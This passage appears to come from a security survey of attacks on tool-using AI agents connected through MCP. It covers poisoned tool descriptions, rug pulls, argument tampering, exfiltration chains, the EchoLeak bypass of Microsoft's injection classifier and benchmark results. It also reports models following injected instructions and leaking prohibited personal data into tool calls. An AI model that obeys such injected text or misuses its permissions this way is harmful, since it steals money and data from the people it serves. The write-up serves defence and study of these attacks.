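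The attacker needs to control one tool definition that the shop has loaded. They don't need access to the shop's computers or knowledge of what any ticket contains. They usually misuse the agent's permission to call a different tool, here lookup_order, so restricting track_parcel itself gives little protection. In every test case in *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a legitimate tool carries out the harmful action and the poisoned tool never has to run.

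The wording of a hostile instruction matters more in a tool description than in a tool's output, such as a ticket. Wang and colleagues recommend three parts: a condition that triggers the action, the action itself, and a plausible reason for it. They also took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants them in tool outputs, and put them in descriptions instead. On Qwen3-8b, a small model, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and 0% with it off, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for their own cases. They suggest that a tool's output gets more attention because it is the newest text in the context, while a command in a description, with no condition attached, is one line in a long list.

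An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's other fields. Shen and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company CyberArk in which an instruction worked when placed in an extra field that isn't part of a normal schema. A reviewer who reads only the main description would miss such an instruction.

### Interference with another server's tool

Suppose instead that the courier's description includes a false rule that every refund must go through a clearing account. A staff member asks for a genuine refund on order 5521. The model calls issue_refund with the right order and amount, but with the attacker's account. Shen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a weather tool's description leads the agent to add a hidden recipient whenever it sends an email.

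Here too the attacker controls one tool definition, but it has to share a context with the tool they want to affect. They misuse the authority behind a call that the user requested, and only one argument is wrong. The check on account numbers described earlier would stop the refund, but a hidden recipient is harder to catch if nobody has written a rule for that field. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) tests both kinds of attack, using MCPTox cases that overwrite an existing argument and cases from another benchmark that add an argument outside the scope of the user's task.

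Some authors call this interference "tool shadowing", but *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a simpler attack, in which a hostile server registers a tool under the same name as a trusted one. If the harness keeps the hostile version, the attacker's server receives the call and any data in it. The attacker thus misuses the permission to share data with the trusted tool.

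### Definitions changed after approval

In an attack that researchers call a rug pull, a server offers a harmless tool definition during testing and replaces it with a hostile one later. Shaikh and Montaruli studied eleven frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's interface, and found that all twelve set-ups request the tool list at most once per session. None of the frameworks compares the new list with the previous one, so altered text takes effect at the next session without warning.

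The attacker has to control the server, or its updates, after the shop has approved it. They may be the original author or someone who took over the project later. They misuse the approval that the shop's employees gave to different text. Once the new definition is in the context, it works like any other poisoned description, so the success rates for poisoning apply here too. None of these studies measured how often servers make such a change.

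### Metadata written to win the choice

The shop might have two parcel trackers from different suppliers. One supplier can make the model prefer its tracker by filling the tool's description with likely search words or by claiming that the tracker is the most accurate. The supplier needs to control only its own tool's name and description, and to have the tool listed alongside the other tracker. It misuses the agent's discretion to choose a tool, and gains whatever data the agent passes to its tracker.

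The wording of a tool's description can strongly affect whether a model selects the tool. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Faghih and colleagues that changed tools' descriptions but not their functions. Some of the edits increased a tool's use more than tenfold. An attacker can also automate the writing. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes ToolHijacker, which optimizes the text of a tool's documentation until the model selects the tool.

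Newer models resist persuasive wording somewhat better than older ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies WebMCP, a proposed way for web pages to offer tools to agents, and compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five conditions relied on how the hostile tool was described. On average, the newer models called the tool less often than the older ones in three of these (59% of the time versus 74%, 39% versus 52%, and 17% versus 35%) and equally often in the other two. In two conditions that relied only on the tool being present, the newer models still called it 94% and 100% of the time.

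Advertising is hard to distinguish from attack, because honest suppliers also describe their tools favourably so that the model will choose them. A scanner that looks for commands will not flag "fast and reliable", and the harm may depend entirely on what the supplier does with the data.

### Coverage against MCP-38

The MCP-38 taxonomy, published in March 2026, has separate entries for poisoned descriptions, interference across servers, changed definitions and manipulated preferences. It also has separate entries for instructions in other schema fields and imitation of a trusted tool's name, both of which are easy to miss when searching only for "description".

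Shen and colleagues group threats by the kind of remedy they need. They place changed definitions with identity and supply-chain problems, which need cryptographic remedies, and the others with manipulation of meaning, which is addressed by checking the text. The division is useful, though some entries overlap. For example, a description stuffed with search terms appears as an example of both name spoofing and preference manipulation.

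None of the taxonomy's 38 entries specifically covers an instruction split among several tool descriptions that each look harmless. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) cites one such attack, ShareLock. Shen and colleagues included only threats that someone had already demonstrated, so the taxonomy will tend to lag behind new attacks.

### MCPTox

MCPTox was the first large test of tool poisoning. Wang, Gao and colleagues took 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, which language models wrote and people reviewed. (The paper's counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.) Each case puts one poisoned definition in the system prompt beside a server's real tools, gives the model a harmless request, and records the call the model proposes. An attack succeeds if the model proposes the harmful call to a legitimate tool. The test doesn't execute the calls, so it doesn't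 measure the damage they would cause.

The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 34.3%, and it refused more often than any other model, though in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack even though the description had clearly influenced the model.

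Attacks meant to alter an argument of a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at a rate of 46.7%. Attacks meant to make the model call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for something the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% of the time when they relied on a general rule about other actions. Adding stock injection phrases raised the average success rate by only two or three percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one such phrase reduced the success rate of argument tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognize.

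Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. There is good evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability, since all four sizes of Qwen3 became much more vulnerable with reasoning turned on. The evidence that size increases it is weaker, because with reasoning on, attacks succeeded less often against the 14-billion-parameter version than the 8-billion one (27.1% against 41.8%), and less often against the largest version than the 32-billion one.

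### Results on newer models

Karamchandani and colleagues reran 203 MCPTox cases for which they could reproduce the scoring. The attacks succeeded 32.0% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 9.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving the poisoned tools names that openly suggested a threat lowered GPT-5-mini's rate to 21.0%. Most of that drop, 8.5 of 11 points, also occurred with harmless names of similar length and form, so small differences between models on this benchmark may mean little. Attackers can also choose the tool names, and would presumably choose ones that make the attack more likely to succeed.

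The broadest recent test is by Shaikh and Montaruli, who ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through the same twelve set-ups in July 2026. Each agent had access to an honest server with file and web tools, a hostile server, and a folder with a planted secret. Unlike MCPTox, the test executed the calls. Across all valid runs, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, with very large differences between models:

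| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The difference between 22.9% and MCPTox's 36.5% doesn't show that agents have become safer, because the two tests use different attacks and different rules for success, and some of the newer scenarios put the hostile text in a tool's output. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had one of the highest rates on MCPTox, 70.9%, but one of the lowest on the newer test. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how well each model did its ordinary task without an attack, so a model that seldom completes tool calls could look resistant.

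Comparisons within the newer test are more reliable. The attack success rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Sonnet 5, while Mistral's doubled between two versions of its large model. Newer models are not always safer, and the most capable ones are no longer reliably the most vulnerable. Refusals have also become common in some models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, whereas every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time. However, in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the injection and still made the harmful call.

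Two features of the test affect how to interpret the low rates. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't adapt the scenarios to each model, and they acknowledge that some models may have seen similar attacks in training, since the scenarios came largely from published techniques. The test also counts outcomes of different severity as successes. Of the 2,113 successful runs, 742 sent a request to the attacker's address, and 255 of those delivered the planted secret. In another 1,067, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to a tool on the hostile server. The server only recorded the call in this test, but a real attacker running it would have received the call's contents.

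The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios before any text reached the model. Five other frameworks would have failed or dropped one definition when names clashed, so the researchers' own code merged the lists and kept the hostile version. This makes the test somewhat harsher than ordinary use of those five frameworks.

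### What the proposed remedies leave open

**Pinned definitions.** When a tool is approved, the host can store a hash of its definition, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does. The host can then block the tool if a later version doesn't match. This stops silent changes to a description, but it doesn't protect against a definition that was malicious from the start or a server that changes its code and leaves the definition alone. Honest suppliers also revise their descriptions, and employees who have to approve every revision may stop reading them.

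Shen and colleagues recommend that suppliers cryptographically sign their tool definitions. A valid signature shows which key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, so it helps against impostors and tampering in transit. It doesn't show that the text is harmless, because a malicious supplier can sign a poisoned description, and so can anyone who steals a supplier's key.

**Review at installation.** A person or a program can read the definition before the shop accepts it, but a person may not see all the text the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines instructions written in characters that an approval screen doesn't display. Attacks with hidden or encoded text never succeeded in the 209 runs that Shaikh and Montaruli classed as Unicode encoding, so the danger seems to depend on the method and the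 model. An automated scan can detect such characters, but it is less reliable on ordinary prose. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length, rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed attacks phrased as policies or written in other languages.

Those error rates matter more when poisoned tools are rare. If 100 of 10,000 descriptions were hostile and the same rates applied, the scanner would catch about 44 of them and raise about 710 false alarms, so only one warning in 17 would be correct. Six of the nine false alarms in the study came from descriptions that recommended another tool on the same server, which is useful advice but looks like an attempt to steer the agent.

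Checking a tool's code instead of its description can miss attacks written into the description. *PACE* (2026) considers versions of a tool with identical code and interfaces but different descriptions written by an attacker. A check that looks only at the code must give them all the same verdict, even if just one of them leads the agent to leak a secret. TRUSTDESC, a proposal described in *Weighing the Envelope*, avoids this by replacing the supplier's description with one generated from the code. The shop would need the code for this, and some suppliers don't publish it.

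**Isolation between servers.** The shop could give track_parcel to a separate agent that has no access to issue_refund or send_email. The courier's description would then never share a context with those tools, which protects the shop even if the description completely misleads the model. The separate agent could still leak whatever the shop gives it, such as a customer's address. It also has to return an answer to the main agent, and a free-text answer can carry an instruction. A weaker form of isolation keeps all the tools in one context and labels each definition with its server, but the model can ignore the labels.

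Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organizations in five disclosures, and all five were rejected. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on MCP's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted, and the maintainers of MCP's own software kit wanted the host to review tool calls instead. Each position is defensible for a component whose users choose their servers carefully. But if the shop installs the courier's tool with default settings, it probably gets none of the protections described above.

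## Attacks that misuse permissions the agent already holds

An attacker can often do harm with the tools already on the shop's list, even though hostile text can't add new ones. An attacker who controls which permitted call the agent makes, or one argument in a call, can take money or customer records while the agent stays within its permissions.

### A different tool

Suppose a staff member asks the agent to summarize ticket 318. The lamp the customer bought works, but the customer's message tells the agent to refund the order.

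1. The agent calls read_ticket(318), as the task requires.
2. The model follows the message and proposes a refund of £48 for order 5521, to the account that paid.
3. Capability gating allows the call, because issue_refund is on the agent's list.
4. The harness pays the money.

All three arguments are correct, so the call passes the three checks described earlier. But nobody at the shop decided to give a refund. To stop the payment, the permission check must also account for the task, which was to write a summary.

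Microsoft (2025) gives a similar example with email. If an application can send messages for its user, an attacker could get it to send the user's colleagues a link to a fraudulent website. The usual checks for forged senders would pass the message because it comes from the user's account.

The wording of the staff member's request affects how easily anyone can spot such an attack. A refund is clearly out of place when the request is for a summary. If the request had been "deal with ticket 318", a refund could have been a reasonable step, and the model would have had to judge whether this customer was owed one.

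### The right tool with the attacker's argument

Now suppose the staff member asks the agent to refund the customer who wrote ticket 318. The model reads the ticket, looks up the order and fills in the three arguments of issue_refund:

| Argument | Where the model gets the value | Where the value should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The ticket's order field | The ticket's order field, checked against the customer's account |
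| Amount | lookup_order | lookup_order |
| Account | The customer's message | The shop's record of the payment |

Only the account is wrong, as in the refund that the per-call check stopped earlier. Someone who bought the lamp with a stolen card could use this to have the refund paid into their own account. The agent would accurately report that it had refunded £48 for order 5521, and the staff member would have little reason to look further.

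The message doesn't need to contain an instruction. If the customer writes that they have changed banks and gives a new account number, the model may use it, because it needs an account number to do what the staff member asked. A filter that searches for commands would find nothing. Attacks that altered an argument were the most successful kind in MCPTox.

### A chain of permitted calls

To steal data, an attacker usually needs the agent to read something private and then send it out. Suppose the staff member asks the agent to reply to ticket 318, and the message in that ticket requests details of other orders for the same lamp, supposedly to check whether the fault is common.

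1. The agent reads the ticket.
2. It calls lookup_order for several other purchases. Support work often involves such lookups, so the calls pass.
3. It calls send_email with a reply to the customer who wrote the ticket. A rule that restricts replies to that customer passes this call too.
4. The reply contains other people's names and addresses.

The shop allowed the agent to read order records and to write to customers, but it never decided that this customer could see those records. If *d* is a piece of data and *r* a recipient, then

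may read(*d*) and may send to(*r*) do not imply may pass(*d*, *r*).

This makes it hard to set permissions by going through a list of tools. An agent with 20 data sources and 10 destinations needs only 30 ordinary permissions, but it has 200 possible source-destination pairs, and the shop may want to forbid many of them.

In 2025, researchers demonstrated a proof-of-concept attack that starts in much the same way, against the MCP server of Atlassian, a workplace software company (Willison, *33 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*). An outsider submits a malicious support ticket, and an employee later runs an AI action connected to that server.

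An agent can leak data through an action that doesn't look like sending it. Microsoft points out that an application with permission to write to public code repositories could publish a secret there. A tool call can leak information even if its arguments contain no secret. If the attacker can see whether the agent called a certain tool, they can use hostile text to instruct the agent to call it only when the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, which reveals one bit to the attacker.

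Siu and colleagues describe a chain in which an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later makes the whole repository readable by everyone. Each step may serve the user's task, and only the combination exposes the file. A check that evaluates each tool call separately can miss the exposure even if it evaluates every call correctly.

### Text that looks like part of the task

An obvious override tells the model to disregard its instructions and do something else. The model has reason to reject it because the wording resembles attacks it may have seen in training and the action has nothing to do with the user's request. In *AdapTools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning models produced when rejecting injected calls and found that the models often classed a call as a security risk or as unrelated to the task.

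Injected text is harder to detect when it resembles the task. A customer who names a new account in a refund request is on topic and hasn't mentioned the model or its instructions. The model can't ignore the message, because it has to read the complaint to do its job. It would have to determine whether the customer is authorized to redirect the refund, but it can't do that from the message alone.

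An honest customer who has closed a bank account might send exactly the same words, so a detector that looks only at the text must give both customers the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 customers a year ask for a refund to a new account in similar words, and five of them are lying. A detector that flags the wording stops all five frauds but also 995 honest requests, while one that accepts it lets all 1,000 through. More training data wouldn't help, because only the payment records distinguish the two groups.

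Sometimes the user has asked the agent to follow the page that contains the attack. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration by PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent. The attacker's text was on a web page that served as an integration guide, a set of instructions for connecting one piece of software to another. It led the agent to collect login details and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in its browser. A programmer who gives an agent such a guide wants it to carry out the steps, so a rule against obeying web pages would prevent the agent from doing what the programmer asked. The text in this case was in a font one pixel high, which a filter could look for, but an attacker could also write the harmful step in plain view among the others.

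### A definition of injection that includes the task

Since the same refund can be proper or fraudulent, a definition of injection has to cover more than the call itself. The definition that Siu and colleagues proposed in March 2026, mentioned earlier, also takes in the source of the instruction and the user's task. To state it exactly, they begin with five functions that an ideal observer could compute:

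- *I* finds the inputs that worked as instructions for an action.
- *L* finds the sources of an input.
- *Hₚ* extracts the user's objective, *o₀*, from the request.
- *Hₜᵣ* equals 1 if the trajectory so far serves that objective, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Hₐ* does the same for the next action.

Let *Sₜ* be the set of sources that the system has authenticated at step *t*, such as a logged-in employee. An action *aₜ* results from indirect prompt injection when at least one source *s* of its instructions satisfies

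*s* ∉ *Sₜ* and *Hₐ*(*aₜ*, *Trₜ₋₁*, *o₀*) = 0

An action results from prompt injection when an unauthenticated source supplied the instruction and the action doesn't serve the user's task. Suppose an agent is summarizing customers' emails, and one email contains an instruction to send all customer data to an outside address. If the agent sends the data, this is injection, because the instruction came from an outsider and the action has nothing to do with the summary. An agent that helps a user cook by setting the oven to the temperature in a recipe has not been injected, because setting the oven serves the task.

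Siu and colleagues build the definition from two of four properties that they require of a secure action:

- Task alignment means that the agent may pursue the user's objective at all, and that the trajectory so far serves it.
- Action alignment means that the next action serves the objective. A cooking assistant that a user has asked for recipes lacks this property if it switches on the microphone to pick up talk about food.
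- Source authorization means that the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation means that every source of the information in a call has permission to pass it to the destination. An assistant that tells one user about another user's grocery budget breaks this condition.

Issuing a refund during a summary task violates action alignment, and including other customers' addresses in a reply violates data isolation. The list is useful because it separates these two mistakes, which need different checks.

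Nobody can compute the five functions exactly. The first identifies which inputs caused an action, which Siu and colleagues describe as an open problem in the study of how models work, where only coarse approximations exist so far. They present the functions as a specification of what a defence would have to estimate. They also analysed 87 papers and found that every attack in them violates at least one of the four properties, though they don't claim the list is complete.

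### The payment-card example

Siu and colleagues return to their cooking assistant to show why action alignment isn't enough. A user asks it to order ingredients for tonight's dinner. The recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a card ending in certain digits. The assistant buys the right ingredients and pays with that card.

Siu and colleagues state that both kinds of alignment hold here. The trajectory is still about dinner, so *Hₜᵣ* = 1, and paying for the ingredients serves the task, so *Hₐ* = 1. They still call the purchase a security violation, because the choice of card came from a recipe website, and only the user should make that choice. This is the same kind of attack as the refund to a different account.

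Their combined formula gives a different result. It counts an action as secure if and only if all of these conditions hold:

1. *o₀* is an objective that the agent may pursue, and *Hₜᵣ* = 1.
2. *Hₐ* = 1.
3. Every source *s* of the instructions satisfies *s* ∈ *Sₜ* or *Hₐ* = 1.
4. Every source has permission to pass information to the destination.

Deleting the third condition would never change the result, because the second condition already requires *Hₐ* = 1, which makes the third condition true. The "or" in the third condition lets a user tell the assistant to follow a recipe. Without the "or", the formula would reject the oven temperature because the website isn't an authenticated source.

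The purchase with the recipe's card satisfies the first three conditions under the values Siu and colleagues give. It also falls outside their definition of indirect prompt injection, which requires *Hₐ* = 0. This contradicts their claim that source authorization is necessary even when both kinds of alignment hold.

The fourth condition, data isolation, might still reject the purchase. Siu and colleagues record permissions as a graph whose edges show which sources may access or influence which others. If the graph had no edge from the recipe site to the payment service, the call would fail. They don't apply this argument to the card, and it works only if payment is a separate destination. If a single checkout tool takes both the ingredients and the card, the site needs an edge to that tool to supply the ingredients, and that edge also lets it supply the card.

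*Hₐ* could instead be set to 0, on the grounds that paying with a card the user didn't choose doesn't serve the user. The formula would then reject the purchase, but the example would no longer show why source authorization is needed as a separate property. Computing *Hₐ* would also require knowing who may choose the card, which the source condition was supposed to establish.

The difficulty comes from judging the call as a whole. In a single purchase, the recipe may properly determine the ingredients and may not determine the card. A rule that accepts everything from the recipe lets the attack through, and a rule that accepts nothing from it prevents the assistant from doing its job. One way out is to judge each argument separately. For a call with arguments *v₁*, …, *vₖ*, let *Dᵢ* be the set of sources that may determine argument *i*. The call is acceptable only if

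*L*(*vᵢ*) ⊆ *Dᵢ* for every *i*

For issue_refund, only the payment record or an authorized employee may determine the account, so the harness blocks the refund to a new account even if it fits the task. The harness needs a list of permitted sources like this for every tool, and it must also track where each value came from. Tracking is simple when the model copies an account number and harder when it has paraphrased or combined several texts.

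### The lethal trifecta

For data theft, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simpler test that ignores the individual call. An agent is exposed if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker can write
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that can access private data, reads text containing the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

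The support agent has all three, because it can call lookup_order, read_ticket and send_email. None of these tools is unusual or badly designed. The shop could remove one of the three by having staff send every reply themselves, although they would still need to check each reply for other customers' details.

The trifecta doesn't cover every attack on the shop. If the shop removed lookup_order and send_email, the agent could no longer look up or email customer records, but a ticket could still lead it to pay a refund, because stealing money requires only hostile content and a tool that can make payments.

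Willison mainly worries that people create the combination without noticing. MCP makes it easy to connect tools from different suppliers. The shop might install a tool that reads internal files, another that searches the web and a third that posts messages. An employee who reviewed each tool separately could approve all three, because the danger comes from putting them in one agent. A single server can also supply the whole combination. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues written by anyone, read private repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could leak private data.

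He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A user who combines tools from several suppliers has no single vendor to do that. These routes are also easy to overlook, since any tool that can request a web address, load an image or offer a link to click can send data out.

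Willison writes that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that has all three features. That is now too strong for some models, since Anthropic's newest models failed in fewer than 2% of runs in the July 2026 test of hostile MCP servers described earlier. But his conclusion doesn't depend on a high failure rate, because an attacker can keep trying. He argues that in web security, a defence that stops 95% of attacks has failed. The trifecta shows whether theft is possible, and a model's failure rate helps to estimate how likely it is.

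### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their organization's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025) gives their account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

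The input was an email, which anyone outside the organization could send. Microsoft used a classifier to stop injected prompts before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the email to its human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or any other AI. They also made the email relevant to many ordinary workplace questions, so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question for which it retrieved the email, without opening the email or pointing Copilot to it.

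The attack used Copilot's permission to search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history on the employee's behalf. The attacker, an outsider, couldn't log in to Copilot, but sent an email asking for the most sensitive information in the model's context, which could include the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had fetched.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to act for it. This resembles the case of Hardy's compiler, although Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" only when the authenticated user making the request lacks the permission.

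Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, but the application that displayed its answers automatically fetched any images they linked to. The hostile email led the model to put an image address containing the stolen data in its answer to the employee, so the data left when the application requested the image. Microsoft had two protections against this. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The page also loaded images only from an approved list of sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that could fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on.

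In the trifecta's terms, the employee's files were the private data, the email was the hostile content, and the image request was the means of sending data out. Checking Copilot's tools for one that sends messages wouldn't have revealed this route. Likewise, the shop's agent could leak customer records even without send_email if the page where staff read its summaries loads images from any address.

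Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't need to do anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes two changes, partly from secondhand reports. Copilot began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, which leaves fewer ways for data to leak out. Organizations also gained options to exclude outside messages from some contexts, which limits the hostile input that reaches Copilot.

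Microsoft's general account of its defences from July 2025, which doesn't name EchoLeak, explains a similar policy. Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to block the known routes for data to leave, using rules that work whatever the model writes. It had already used such rules after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an earlier leak through images. They are more dependable than a classifier, but only for routes that somebody has thought of. In 2026, Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* described a hole that Ayush Paul had found in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's Claude. Willison had admired the tool's design for its protection against this kind of theft.

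The EchoLeak vulnerability became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software flaws. It is good evidence that such theft was possible in a major product, but the copy of the record kept by GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

Commentators disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025) described it on the day of publication as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's own claim is narrower and easier to defend. He writes that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the assistant to the malicious material or gave the attacker only very limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

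### Private data in a permitted call

EchoLeak needed an unusual channel to get data out, but an agent can also leak data through a tool call that the user wants it to make. The tool may have a field for notes or customer details, and the model may fill it with something it was allowed to read but not to pass on. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (August 2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues tested how often models do this.

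Each session gave the model an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The task was to draft the background for a neutral product offer, as arguments for a tool called draft_offer_context. The experimenters' policy prohibited all four attributes for this purpose. In most sessions a memo, standing in for text from an attacker, claimed that the attributes were required. The researchers varied two things:

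- The memo had six levels of pressure. The lowest had no memo, only empty fields where the attributes would fit. Higher levels called the fields required, warned that leaving them out would block the launch, and finally claimed that a compliance manager had overridden the policy.
- The privacy policy had four levels. At the lowest, the model received no rule, although the attributes were still prohibited in the experimenters' records. The next level gave a general rule to share as little data as possible, and the third named the four attributes and prohibited sending them. The strictest level also stated that the prohibition outranked any memo or claim of authority.

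Five models each went through all 24 combinations once, which made 120 sessions. A session counted as a leak if at least one of the four values appeared in the arguments. The numbers of leaks, out of six sessions for each model and policy, were as follows:

| Model | No visible rule | General rule | Named attributes | Rule outranks memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
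| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All models (out of 30) | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 |

Of the 120 sessions, 60 leaked, but the 120 include 30 in which the model filled in a form and had no rule against it. Among the 90 sessions with a restriction, 40 (44%) leaked, which is a better measure of how often the model disobeyed. Sessions that leaked usually leaked nearly everything, with an average of 3.25 of the four values.

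Firmer rules helped overall. Both DeepSeek models stopped leaking under the strictest one, but the three Claude models together still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. With one session for each combination, the sample is too small to rank the models, since a single different result would change a model's rate under one policy by almost 17 percentage points. Haiku's low total is especially uncertain, because the researchers could recover usable arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses, and the other 10 couldn't count as leaks.

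The study doesn't show how much of the leakage the hostile memo caused. One session in six had no memo, and Dong and colleagues don't report leaks separately for each level of pressure. The form had places for the four attributes, which may have encouraged the models to fill them in. The memo, the policy and the personal data were parts of one labelled prompt, so the agent never retrieved the memo through a tool as it would retrieve a customer's ticket. The researchers captured the call's arguments without sending them, so the results show that models often put prohibited data into a call, but not how often an outsider could obtain it.

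Dong and colleagues use a rule that judges each field separately. A piece of data *d* from source *s*, placed in field *f* for purpose *p* and recipient *r*, is a violation unless the policy allows that exact combination:

allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*)

A rule about where data may go is more specific than permission to read the data or call a tool. The shop could let the agent send a customer's address from lookup_order to a courier for delivery but forbid it from including that address in an email to another customer. Stopping the refund attack also requires a rule about which sources may determine a value such as the account number.

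A model could also obey the ban on copying and still let a private fact influence another argument. To test this, the researchers changed only the person's income in 60 further calls with the two DeepSeek models. The product tier stayed at "standard" in all 60, so the test found no effect for these two models and this field. The models chose the expected tier in all 30 control calls, where the policy allowed income to determine it, so the test could have detected an effect.

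The models' written replies did not reliably show what they had put in the arguments. In their 26 leaking sessions, the two DeepSeek models never used language that suggested they were making an exception to a rule. A staff member who saw only the agent's reply would have had no warning. Software that compared the arguments with the four known values could have found all of these leaks.

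## Attacks that reach beyond the requester's permissions

In the refund examples, a customer led the agent to misuse a staff member's right to pay refunds. An agent can also give its own user something the user has no right to. This requires no hidden text, because the user can ask for it directly.

### A valid credential and an unauthorized request

Suppose the shop now has 40 employees and a second agent that answers their questions about pay and holidays. This agent also prepares the payroll, so it logs in to the personnel database with an administrator's credential. A warehouse worker, who can open only their own record in the ordinary personnel software, asks the agent for everyone's salary.

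1. The shop's login system confirms who the worker is.
2. The model proposes a call that reads all 40 salary records.
3. The harness sends the call to the database with the agent's credential.
4. The database confirms that the credential is genuine and that its holder may read every record, and returns them all.
5. The agent shows the worker the list.

Every identity here is genuine. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which determines whether they may do a particular thing. The shop authenticated both the worker and the agent, but it checked authorization only for the agent. Siu and colleagues, who use a similar example, write the condition as

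(*u*, *r*) ∉ *R* and (*a*, *r*) ∈ *R*

where *R* is the set of permitted pairs, *u* is the user, *a* is the agent and *r* is the resource, here the personnel database.

Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of source authorization, but their definition of that property requires only an authenticated source, and the login system has authenticated the worker. Their combined formula still rejects the call under its data isolation condition, because the query comes from the worker, who has no permission to reach the database. But if the harness records the agent as the source of the query instead of the worker, the call passes.

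The shop could add a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it to show employees only their own records. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports warnings from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, that users can get a model to ignore such a rule with their prompts. They recommend limiting each query to what the user could read in the normal software, before any records reach the model. The call would then need both (*u*, *r*) ∈ *R* and (*a*, *r*) ∈ *R*.

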